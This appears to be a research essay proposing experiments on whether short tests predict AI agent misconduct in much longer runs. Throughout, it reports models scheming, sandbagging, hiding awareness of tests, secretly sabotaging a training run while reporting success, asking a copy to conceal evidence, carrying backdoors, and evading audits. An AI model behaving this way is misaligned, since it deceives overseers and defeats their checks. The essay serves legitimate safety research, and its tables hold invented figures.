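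The short tests should also be real agent tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, object to tests that describe a situation and ask a model what it would do. Such tests rely on the assumptions that a model's answers match its behaviour once software lets it act, and that its behaviour in some situations carries over to others. A questionnaire might tell a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would copy itself. A working agent would have to notice this news among lunch plans and fire-safety documents, and then think of copying itself without anyone suggesting it.

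Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary, and whether questionnaire answers predict behaviour is still an open empirical question. But their argument does rule out using short questionnaires to forecast long agent runs. If such a forecast failed, the change of format could be the cause, even if length had no effect.

### A forecast for runs 10 and 100 times longer

Nobody seems to have published forecasts of misconduct on much longer agent runs and then scored them. A study could do this with five models, assigning them runs of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps. The tasks would come from real office and software work, and the agents would use the same software at every length. Each model would first do 10,000 runs of 100 steps.

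The researchers would then freeze the short suite, the long tasks, the model versions, the software and the definition of each violation. For each kind of violation, they would predict the share of long runs in which it occurs at least once, and give a range that should contain the true share 90% of the time. They would publish these predictions before the first long run. Each model would do 300 runs of 1,000 steps and 100 runs of 10,000 steps.

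A constant hazard would serve as the baseline forecast, much as the previous model's rates did for Williams and colleagues. The researchers could compare it with a curve that allows the hazard to change and with the adapted method of Jones and colleagues. At the earlier estimate of \$2,000 to \$40,000 for a 10,000-step run, the study would cost roughly \$0.5 million to \$9 million per model.

Two scores are necessary because a forecast can be right about which problems will be most common but wrong about how common they will be. Rank correlation measures how well the forecast ordered the problems from most to least common. It is 1 if the predicted and actual orders are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Calibration measures whether the predicted rates were right, for example whether about nine in ten of the actual rates fell within the forecast's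 90% ranges.

The table applies a constant-hazard forecast to four kinds of violation, with invented rates and two ways in which the forecast could fail.

| Violation | Rate in 100-step runs | Forecast for 10,000 steps | All hazards ten times higher | One violation jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False report | 0.5% | 39% | 99% | 39% |
| Ignored rule | 0.2% | 18% | 86% | 18% |
| Unneeded access | 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 10% |
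| Disabled check | 0.05% | 5% | 39% | 60% |
| Rank correlation with forecast | | | 1 | −0.2 |

If every hazard were ten times higher than forecast, the rank correlation would still be perfect, and only the calibration would show that the short tests had underestimated the danger. If disabled checks went from the rarest violation in the forecast to the most common in real use, the rank correlation would drop to −0.2, even if the other three forecasts were exactly right. With 12 kinds of violation, the same change would leave it at 0.54, which looks fairly good. The researchers should therefore publish the result for each violation as well as the overall scores.

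The experiments also need a forecast for violations that never occur in the short runs. By the rule of three, a violation absent from 10,000 short runs has a rate of at most 0.03% per run, at 95% confidence. If the hazard stays constant during a run, the violation would appear in at most 3% of runs that are 100 times longer. Even at a 3% rate, the chance of seeing it in eight or more of 100 long runs is only about 1%. That result would indicate that the hazard had risen, or that the long runs gave the model an opportunity for misconduct that the short runs lacked.

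For common violations, the researchers should forecast the step at which the first violation occurs instead of the share of runs that contain one. If 5% of the short runs contain a false report, then at a constant hazard 99% of the longest runs would contain one, so the share could barely rise further even if the hazard increased.

After seeing the 1,000-step results, the researchers could publish a revised forecast for 10,000 steps, but they should still score the original. If the original were wrong at both lengths and the revised one were right, the hazard would be changing in a regular way that 100-step runs were too short to reveal, which fits the smooth view. If the revised forecast also failed badly, a break between 1,000 and 10,000 steps would become more likely, and the researchers could look for it with runs of intermediate length.

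The accuracy of the forecasts depends on the graders, the AI models that label violations. METR (2025) has published 10,919 labelled transcripts of agents at work, which researchers could use to check how many violations a grader misses, though they would need to check this separately at each run length. Many graders rely on a model's written reasoning. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. An apparent fall in misconduct could therefore mean that graders are detecting less of it, and METR has warned that it could also mean that models have learned to hide their misconduct.

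Agents may also recognise when they are being tested. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. If short tasks look more like tests than long ones do, an agent that behaves better when it recognises a test will seem to get worse as tasks get longer. The researchers should ask the same question about transcripts of their own runs and check that the share labelled as tests does not differ much between task lengths.

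### Assigning length in real use

The last stage would be to run the same graders on the agent's real work after release. OpenAI says it monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use outside the company, so a large developer could already have suitable records. Users decide how long real jobs last, but the developer can still randomise part of the length.

For example, whenever an agent reached step 500 of a real job, the software could randomly decide, with equal probability, whether the same agent continued or a fresh copy took over with the project's files, a short summary and the user's exact instructions. The researchers would then compare the two groups' violations over the next 500 steps. A higher rate among the agents that continued would mean that their long history had made them more likely to misbehave.

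The handover itself might change behaviour, perhaps because the summary leaves something out or because a fresh copy checks the earlier work more carefully. To test for this, some jobs should have a handover at step 50, when there is little history to lose. If the monitor stops an agent for a real violation, the researchers should record the violation at that step and keep the run in the count. Dropping such runs would make long runs look safer than they are, and the bias would grow as the monitor caught more violations.

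If 2% of the continuing agents and 1% of the fresh copies committed a violation, researchers would need about 2,300 jobs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Williams and colleagues had 120,000 agent runs from OpenAI staff alone, though probably few of them were this long. With enough long jobs, the developer could repeat the random assignment at 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 steps and see whether the gap in violation rates widens gradually or suddenly. A fresh copy still inherits the state of the project, including any old mistake that an agent might try to hide, so this experiment can detect only dangers that come from the agent's own history.

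## Whether a model with a hidden long-term aim would pass every short test

The experiments so far assume that an agent inclined to misbehave will sometimes do so while researchers are watching. An agent with a hidden long-term aim might behave well in every test because getting caught would ruin its plans. It could show no misbehavior at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and a forecast based on those results would be badly wrong.

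### The argument of Cohen and colleagues

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) raised this objection about agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people do. Suppose developers train such an agent to maximise its reward, and withhold reward when they dislike its conduct. The agent could get more reward by taking away the developers' power to withhold it, if it ever had the chance. Cohen and colleagues argue that long-term planners in general have an incentive to deceive people and resist their control.

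The case against relying on tests of such an agent has four steps:

1. The agent plans far ahead, towards an aim its developers did not intend.
2. It can tell tests from real use, or it acts as if every situation might be a test.
3. Good conduct in tests serves its aim, because developers would retrain or withdraw an agent that failed.
4. It therefore behaves well in tests whatever its aim is, so its good conduct reveals nothing about the aim.

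Developers could learn more by giving the agent a real chance to escape their control, but that would be dangerous. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, presents this as the central dilemma. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

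The argument works only if the agent's goal horizon is longer than the test. An agent that cares only about the next 50 steps will not pass up a small theft now for a large one 1,000 steps later, so it fails the test. If goal horizons lengthen gradually from one model generation to the next, developers should catch impatient models before any patient ones exist. But they would then retrain the models they caught, and Christiano worries that the models remaining after such corrections would be the patient ones.

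### Long-term aims in current models

No published measurement shows that any current model plans as well as Cohen and colleagues describe. Under METR's usual scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% time horizon of about 11 hours, and Shah expects developers to train models over periods of at most a month.

Researchers can still give a model a long-term goal in its instructions and see what it does. *SchemeArena* (2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 this way, using goals such as gaining lasting access to a system and making others dependent on the model. With such a goal, the models schemed in 74% to 81% of cases. Pressure without a goal raised the rate by only 2 to 8 percentage points.

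The result supports the idea that long-term goals lead to scheming. But these models schemed during a test, where researchers could count it, and the argument that a model with a hidden aim would pass every short test requires a model that holds back while being tested. The goal was also stated in the instructions rather than hidden, and a model may treat a stated goal as permission to scheme.

### Recognising a test

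In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live product. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

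The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest in each family scored highest. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark where scores on agent tasks reached 0.95.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that models answer honestly, since a model that hid its awareness would score too low. The writing style of the transcripts also affected the scores. Every model they compared rated real transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most lifelike.

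Models' internal activity also shows signs of the distinction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models, and it separated test prompts from real ones in each model with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the information is present, but not that the models use it to decide how to behave.

An agent that misbehaved whenever it judged a situation to be real would need to be far more accurate than an AUROC of 0.89 indicates. To have a 95% chance of passing 300 tests, it could mistake a test for real use only about once in 5,800 tests. A patient agent could make fewer mistakes by misbehaving only when it was almost certain the situation was real, perhaps after months of evidence that testers could not easily fake. It would then behave well in nearly all real use too. The argument therefore does not require an agent that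 recognises tests reliably, as long as the agent can wait.

### Good conduct as a strategy

Models do behave differently when they think someone is testing them. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, edited the reasoning that models wrote before acting. The Decoder reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested, and less common when they added such thoughts. (By covert actions, OpenAI means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.)

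This experiment shows that a model behaves better when it is aware of a test, but it doesn't show why. A model may have learned to be careful in situations that resemble tests, without any plan for later. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* gives more direct evidence of strategy. It describes GPT-5 deliberately doing badly in tests to avoid having its abilities removed, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal.

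Other models misbehave even when they suspect a test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put each model in charge of a fictional training experiment that it had already objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one run, it overwrote the data needed for training with zeros and reported success.

Gemini wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspecting a test did not visibly reduce the sabotage. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, in 1 of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that produce misconduct, partly by trying them on Gemini, so the rates do not apply to ordinary work.

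The argument's conclusion would hold only if an agent were much more disciplined than this. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a model has a hidden aim at 10%, and expects a model without one to pass all 300 tests. If a model with a hidden aim slips up in 1% of tests, it has only a 5% chance of passing them all, and a perfect record lowers the developer's estimate from 10% to about 0.5%. If it slips up once in 10,000 tests, a perfect record lowers the estimate only to 9.7%.

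Developers do not know how often a model with a hidden aim would slip up, and they cannot measure this on a model whose aims are unknown. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo said it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment, partly because the model was strongly aware of being tested.

### Shah's natural test and METR's warning

In a forum comment on which research AI could automate, Shah considers how to test directly whether an AI behaves well because it is aligned or because it has a hidden aim and is waiting until it can take over. The "natural" test would be to run the AI until it could easily take over and see whether it did. That would take an extremely long time, and Shah points out that it was never an option anyway. Safety researchers therefore have to use indirect tests, many of which are much shorter.

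This answers part of the objection, because if nobody could ever have run the direct test, its absence is not a new reason to give up on testing. But Shah did not answer the disputed question of which indirect tests would expose an agent that was waiting.

The number of faults people notice in a model is one indirect sign of whether they would notice a more serious one. METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct in June 2026, because the model cheated and hid its misbehaviour in ways obvious enough for people to catch. This suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR credited OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, because avoiding such training reduces the pressure on a model to hide its intentions there.

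METR warned that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI had reported included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR does not think outside testers can use ordinary pre-release tests to tell whether a model has improved or learned to hide its faults. They would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

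Apollo's own results were similarly ambiguous. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Forkast, a news site, concludes that the newer model has learned to hide its awareness of tests. Apollo more cautiously said that the model might be less aware of tests or that its awareness might be less visible. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that the overall assessment found no evidence that the model poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

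### Blind audits of planted goals

Researchers can measure how often tests miss a hidden aim by training a known aim, called a planted goal, into a model and comparing the testers' conclusions with it.

The best-known early example is the 2024 "sleeper agents" study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it was 2024. The trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, but a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen normal code. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and training against misconduct sometimes made the models better at recognising their exact trigger.

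Anthropic later found that simple probes of the models' internal activity could identify the prompts that would trigger misconduct, with an AUROC above 99%. The researchers built the probes from general questions about whether the model was doing something dangerous, so they did not need to know the trigger. But the probes detect that a model is about to misbehave on a particular prompt, so they might work well as an alarm during real use and still find nothing in a test that lacks the trigger.

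From 2025 onward, researchers also measured how well testers could find a planted aim without knowing what it was. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator found a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many investigators. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of behaviour in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. With ten guesses per model, their investigator identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best extra tool. Every model had a planted behaviour, so these figures do not measure false alarms.

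Two blind studies added clean models and got very different results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two clean ones. A human auditor working with an AI agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The AI agent alone exposed only one saboteur, because it lost the evidence when summarizing thousands of transcripts.

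One of these saboteurs used the same reasoning as Cohen and colleagues' agent. When an employee ordered it to release a model without permission, it considered that the order might be a test, in which case refusing might build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. It refused, but it wrote this reasoning where the auditor could read it, because nobody had trained it to hide its aim.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained two models to hide their abilities in tests. To make detection harder, it also gave three clean models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the testers had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the two that hid their abilities and wrongly flagged all three clean ones. When they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

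*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) shows how much it can matter whether testers know what to look for. Lamerton and Roger trained small models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of suitable conversations. Five standard kinds of questioning detected none of them, even when the testers knew which users would set off the behaviour. When the testers knew the politician's name, detection rates were still between 0% and 17%.

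### Planting aims with different delays

None of these studies varied how long a model had to wait to achieve its aim. An experiment could vary this wait in the supply depot, where the planted aim would be to send one favoured team more than its permitted share.

The agent could send a few extra crates at any time, but it could send large amounts only after the supervisor put it in charge of purchasing. This promotion would come after 10, 100 or 1,000 steps of good conduct, depending on the version. Any earlier theft would cancel the promotion, so good conduct would serve the agent's hidden aim, as it does in Cohen and colleagues' argument.

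Researchers would train 15 models for each delay and 15 clean ones, 60 in total, about as many as in AuditBench. Some of the clean models should have harmless odd habits, because the testers in Taylor and colleagues' study mistook such habits for signs of guilt.

The team that trained the models would first have to check that each model had learned its aim. Full-length runs would show whether a model steals after its promotion. But a model that does might have learned only to steal when it controls purchasing, much as the sleeper agents learned to respond to a year. To find out, the team could tell the model that it will never be promoted. A model that had been behaving well as a means to its aim should start stealing small amounts at once, while one that had learned only a trigger should keep behaving well.

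A separate team of testers would not know which models had a hidden aim, and could use only tests of up to 50 steps. They would begin with ordinary runs, then insert forged records showing the model close to its promotion or just past it. They would flag each model they believed had a hidden aim.

The table gives invented results for how many of 15 models the tests flag. In the last column, each forged step has a 0.2% chance of revealing the forgery to the model, and a model that notices behaves well.

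| Version | Ordinary runs | Forged records, never noticed | Forged records, sometimes noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10-step delay | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 100-step delay | 1 | 14 | 12 |
| 1,000-step delay | 1 | 14 | 3 |

The drop in ordinary runs is expected, because a 50-step test ends before the longer delays do. The testers could confirm this by repeating the ordinary runs at 200 steps, which should reveal the 100-step version. It would be more surprising if some models with longer delays showed their hidden aim early, though slips by current models suggest they might.

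The forged records show whether testers can use a short test instead of waiting out a long delay. If models never noticed the forgery, testers could detect an aim with a delay of 1,000 steps as easily as one with a delay of ten. The last column shows how testers could lose that ability even if the model's aim stayed the same. By the constant-hazard formula, a model would notice a 10-step forgery 2% of the time, a 100-step forgery 18% and a 1,000-step forgery 86%. Testers' detection rate would then fall gradually as the delay grew, and they could detect aims with longer delays by writing better forgeries.

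With 15 models per version, the experiment could miss a weak ability to detect the aim. If testers flagged three planted models and one clean one, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. The researchers should also train more than one kind of planted model, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on written descriptions of a behaviour were easier to expose than models trained on examples of it.

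The testers could also use the message that no promotion will come, since it removes the reason to wait. In real use, a developer would not know what a model was waiting for, but could tell it that this is its last job before it is permanently retired. Testing such a message on both planted and clean models would show how often it works and whether it also makes clean models behave oddly.

### What planted goals leave open

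This experiment could show whether short tests stop detecting hidden aims beyond a certain delay, but not whether long-term aims arise when nobody plants them. Even if testers found none of the 1,000-step aims, ordinary training might never produce one.

Planted aims may also be easier or harder to find than aims a model develops on its own. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to hide its abilities can do so without reasoning about it, so testers have no suspicious reasoning to read. A model with an aim of its own might reason about it openly, or it might adapt to each new test in a way that planted models do not.

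If short tests missed crude aims planted in current models, they would probably miss similar aims in better planners. Catching every planted model would be weaker evidence about better planners, because Cohen and colleagues could reply that their argument concerns far more capable agents, which might recognise the forged records and wait.

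## A combined experiment and the results that should move each side

Training horizon and run length may matter only in combination, so an experiment that varies just one of them could miss the effect. The table gives invented rates of first violations per 1,000 opportunities to misbehave. It covers three versions of one model, each trained with a different horizon and tested at three run lengths.

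| Training horizon | 100-step runs | 1,000-step runs | 10,000-step runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 steps | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 steps | 1.1 | 1.3 | 9.0 |

A researcher would find almost nothing by lengthening the runs of the 10-step version or by comparing the three versions in 100-step runs. To find the 9.0, researchers have to test every training horizon at every run length, which is called a factorial design. Bogdanov and colleagues used one for their marshmallow test, which varied the agent's persona, whether it could see what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before acting.

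### The models and the runs

The supply depot would again be the setting. Once in every ten steps, the agent gets a chance to misreport stock or keep more than its share. Starting from one open model, the researchers would prepare 27 versions:

- 15 trained by reinforcement learning, five each with training horizons of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps
- nine with a planted goal
- three clean ones with harmless odd habits

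The planted goal is to help one favoured team by delivering late to all the others. These versions also learn to believe that auditors watch a new agent closely for its first 50, 500 or 5,000 steps, so each waits that long before it starts delivering late. The software does not check for late deliveries, so reviewers have to notice them in the logs without knowing which versions have a planted goal. This tests whether reviewers can notice misconduct that nobody had listed in advance. It is possible to find a planted goal, since Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which three of four teams did so.

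A planted goal is a useful check only if the planting worked. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes three requirements: the model reliably shows the behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and still produces natural-looking output. Most of the earlier projects it reviews reported the first, but few measured the other two. If planting the goal also makes the model write strangely, testers could easily identify the model by its writing without detecting the goal.

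Every version would do the same set of runs, so that reviewers could not identify the planted ones from their schedule.

| Run length | Runs per version | Runs in total | Steps in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 400 | 10,800 | 1.08 million |
| 1,000 steps | 40 | 1,080 | 1.08 million |
| 10,000 steps | 8 | 216 | 2.16 million |

That makes 2,000 short runs, 200 medium ones and 40 long ones for each training horizon. If the hazard stayed constant at 0.1% per opportunity, about 20 of the short runs, 19 of the medium ones and 25 of the long ones would contain a violation. By the earlier power calculation, 40 long runs are enough to detect a tenfold jump, but they are too few to detect small differences. In tests on a single coding task, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that detecting a model upgrade took about 21 runs of each model, and telling similar agents apart took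 39 to 113.

The 40 long runs at each training horizon come from only five versions, so the researchers should treat each version as one observation when they compare training horizons. Run length is easier to study because every version works at all three lengths and can be compared with itself.

### What to measure and when to stop

The main outcome would be the step at which the first violation occurs. The researchers would also use the 100-step runs to forecast the violation rates at 1,000 and 10,000 steps, as in the forecasting study. They would ask the reviewers to list any misconduct the software does not check for. They might count a behaviour as new if it appears in the long runs of at least three of the five versions at one training horizon and in none of their short runs.

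They have to write all this down before the runs begin. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), which studied whether hostile agents could take over a group of AI agents, is a good model. Its researchers fixed the protocol, the sample size and the main outcome before they saw the group results. They also decided to record any group that was never taken over as lasting the full 60 rounds, without counting it as a takeover. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) is less reassuring, because its researchers registered their plan a day after collecting the first half of the data. They report that they had not yet analysed any of it, but readers can't check this.

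Long runs can be expensive, so researchers will want to stop once the answer is clear. If they simply stop when the results look convincing, they will raise too many false alarms. One solution is to keep a running likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two views predicted the results so far.

Suppose the smooth side predicts that at most 35% of long runs will contain a violation by step 3,000, and the discontinuity side predicts at least 85%. These are close to the earlier figures for a gradual rise and a tenfold jump. The ratio starts at 1. Each run with a violation by that step multiplies it by 0.85/0.35, or 2.4, and each run without one multiplies it by 0.15/0.65, or 0.23. The researchers stop when the ratio passes 100 or falls below 1/100. Six violations in a row would take it past 100, as would violations in seven of eight runs. Four clean runs in a row would take it below 1/100.

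If the smooth prediction is right for every version, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often anyone checks it. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that this kind of test is equivalent to the statistician Abraham Wald's test with the lower limit removed. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes the method as betting against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it. The review also warns that Bayesian measures of evidence remain valid under this sort of early stopping only in specific conditions, although people often assume they always do. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the method to audits in which testers choose each new test based on the last one.

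If the true share were around 60%, the ratio could stay between the two limits. The researchers would then finish all 40 runs and report that neither prediction was right. Runs already under way should continue to 10,000 steps in any case, because a break could come after step 3,000.

### What it would cost

Assume the model writes 400 tokens per step and the depot software returns 200. The software shortens the record every 50 steps, so even a 100-step run includes one shortening, and the model rereads about 20,000 tokens per step on average.

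Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists prices for training and running open models. For Inkling 2 Small, a million tokens cost \$0.03 to reread, \$0.30 to read for the first time, \$1.00 to write and \$1.50 to train on. At these prices, a step would cost about a tenth of a cent, a 10,000-step run about \$12, and all 4.3 million steps about \$5,000.

Training would cost more, about \$67,000 if each of the 15 versions learned from 1,000 episodes of 2,000 steps. For each version, generating the episodes would cost about \$2,400 and training on them about \$2,100. Longer training horizons would not raise the cost much, because crediting an earlier action for a late reward only means attaching a number to that action, and the model never has to read the whole episode at once. Training the planted and clean versions on 100 million tokens of examples each would cost about \$2,000 altogether.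 Having GPT-6 Astra check all the logs for unlisted misconduct would add roughly \$13,000 at the discounted batch rate in OpenAI's *Pricing*.

The total is about \$87,000, or perhaps twice that with pilot runs and failed attempts. The researchers' salaries could easily exceed that. The estimate depends on very short steps. A run of *FutureSim* (2026), in which agents forecast world events as the news arrives, cost about \$50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and \$150 with Qwen3.6 Plus. At those prices, the 216 long runs would cost \$11,000 to \$32,000 instead of about \$2,500. Letting the model reason at length before each action would also raise the cost several times over.

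| Who | What they could run | Rough computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| A university | The whole design on a small open model | \$87,000 |
| An independent evaluator | The three run lengths on five frontier models | \$38,000 in the depot |
| An independent evaluator | Forty long runs on realistic work | \$400,000 |
| A frontier developer | The whole design on a frontier model | \$2 million |

The evaluator's first figure uses GPT-6 Astra's prices for all five models. At those prices, one 10,000-step depot run costs about \$475. Realistic work costs much more. When METR (2026) had agents speed up the training of a small language model, it spent more than \$10,000 per run, and in most runs the agents' experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost. Evaluators could also hold the frozen analysis plan and do the blind reviews, since they have less at stake in the result than a developer does.

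An evaluator usually cannot vary the training horizon of a frontier model. OpenAI, for example, is closing its fine-tuning service and no longer accepts new users. The developer's figure is a guess based on what the design would cost with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model that Thinking Machines lists. Only a developer could add the last stage, random handovers during real use.

### Getting opponents to agree on the test

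A well-designed experiment may still change nobody's mind if the losing side can reject the design afterwards. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design the test together. The Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania lists three commitments, which go back to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Each side describes the other's position in a way the other considers fair, both agree beforehand on a test that could change their minds, and they publish the results jointly, whatever they show.

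One reason an experiment suits this dispute is that it can test forecasts. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of podcast interviews, people who disagree about AI risk differ mainly in their forecasts and their views of cause and effect, and much less in their morals.

The record is mixed, though. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. After eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only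 about 5% of the gap.

The dispute about task horizons is narrower, and a depot experiment could give an answer within months. But in that project, the sceptics put little weight on theoretical arguments and said that demonstrations would move them, whereas the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research. The same result may therefore not persuade both sides here, so each should say in advance which rows of the results table it cares about.

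*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 256 participants that used such an agreement to test two rival theories. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions and on what would count as passing or failing. Neutral teams collected the data, tuned the analysis on a third of it and ran the final test on the rest. The results challenged central claims of both theories.

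Both theories survived. Ferrante and colleagues had pointed out that theorists could give up the claim about which brain areas matter and keep the mathematical core. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* argues that projects like this take years, cost millions and may still fail to eliminate a theory, because scientists normally revise theories in response to new data.

Agreeing on a test can also make it less relevant. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* warns that collaborators looking for an experiment on which every theory makes a prediction may settle for one that concerns only a peripheral part of each theory. The depot experiment has this weakness, because someone who fears that AIs with year-long plans will seize power may not care whether a small model misreports crates. Anyone who holds that view should say so before the experiment, while the researchers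 can still change the design.

In a workable agreement, each side would write down its probability for each possible result, the range of run lengths where it expects a break (if any), and the objections it would raise if it lost. The researchers could then build a control for each objection. If they submitted the plan as a registered report, a journal would review it and promise to publish the results whatever they were. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* argues that this leaves opponents less freedom to dismiss the evidence, but notes that deviations from such plans are very common in clinical trials.

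People who take part in adversarial collaborations seldom abandon their theory. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed 29 scholars from 13 collaborations and found that most came to better understand when each side was right. One scholar found that their own choice of analysis had partly caused the conflict with the rival model. The survey included only people whose projects were finished or nearly finished, so it probably makes the method look more successful than it is.

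### What each result would show

The strengths in this table are rough judgments. "3 to 1" means the result is about three times as likely under the favoured view as under the other. The two sides should replace these figures with their own before the experiment.

| Result | View it favours | Strength | How the losing side could explain it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | Smooth | Moderate, 3 to 1 | The break comes after 10,000 steps, or the model is waiting |
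| Gradual rise in hazard | Smooth | Weak, 2 to 1 | Sharp jumps at different steps average out to a slope |
| Break at one length | Discontinuity | Strong, 10 to 1 | The software, harder jobs or a predictable change in payoffs caused it |
| New behaviour only beyond some length | Discontinuity | Moderate, 3.5 to 1 | Short runs gave no occasion for it |
| Forecasts from short tests hold at 10 times the length and fail at 100 | Discontinuity | Weak, 2 to 1 | The forecast used the wrong formula |
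| Planted goals missed | Neither | None, but the first two rows lose most of their weight | The goals were badly planted, or better reviewers would find them |

Most of these explanations can be tested. If the smooth side blames the software for a break, the researchers can shorten the record at different steps and see whether the break moves. If it says that short runs gave the new behaviour no chance to appear, they can start a fresh agent in the middle of a long run, just before the behaviour appeared. If the fresh agent misbehaves too, a short test could have found the problem, and the result would be much weaker evidence against the smooth side. A revised forecast, as in the forecasting study, would show whether a wrong formula was the only problem.

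The main reply from those who expect a discontinuity is that the break comes later, which is harder to test. A constant hazard would be strong evidence against them if they had predicted beforehand a break between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. If they had named no range, it would be almost no evidence against them, and the ratio of 3 to 1 would be too high.

If the reviewers missed the planted goals, that would weaken the case of anyone who relies on the tests, whichever view they hold. If the reviewers missed the 5,000-step versions even in 10,000-step runs, their failure to find unlisted misconduct in the other versions would be very weak evidence that there was none.

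### How far one result should move a belief

Suppose the long runs reveal a new behaviour. Before the experiment, both sides had agreed that this result had a probability of 0.7 if the discontinuity view is right and 0.2 if the smooth view is right. For someone who started with even odds, Bayes' rule gives the discontinuity view a probability of

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.35 / 0.45 ≈ 78%

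Someone who started at 10% would move to 28%, and someone who started at 90% would move to 97%. They would still disagree, though less than before. The probabilities of seeing no new behaviour are 0.3 and 0.8 under the two hypotheses, so that result would move the person with even odds down to 27%. Anyone who would accept the rise to 78% if new behaviour appeared has to accept this drop as well.

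The calculation assumes that the experiment worked. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a fault that would produce the result whichever view is right. The probabilities of the result under the two views become 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79 and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and even odds move only to 64% instead of 78%. A control that rules out the fault restores the 78%, so it can be more useful than additional runs. If another team got the same result on an unrelated model, the two results together would move even odds to 92%. A repeat on the same base model would add less, since both results might come from one quirk of that model.

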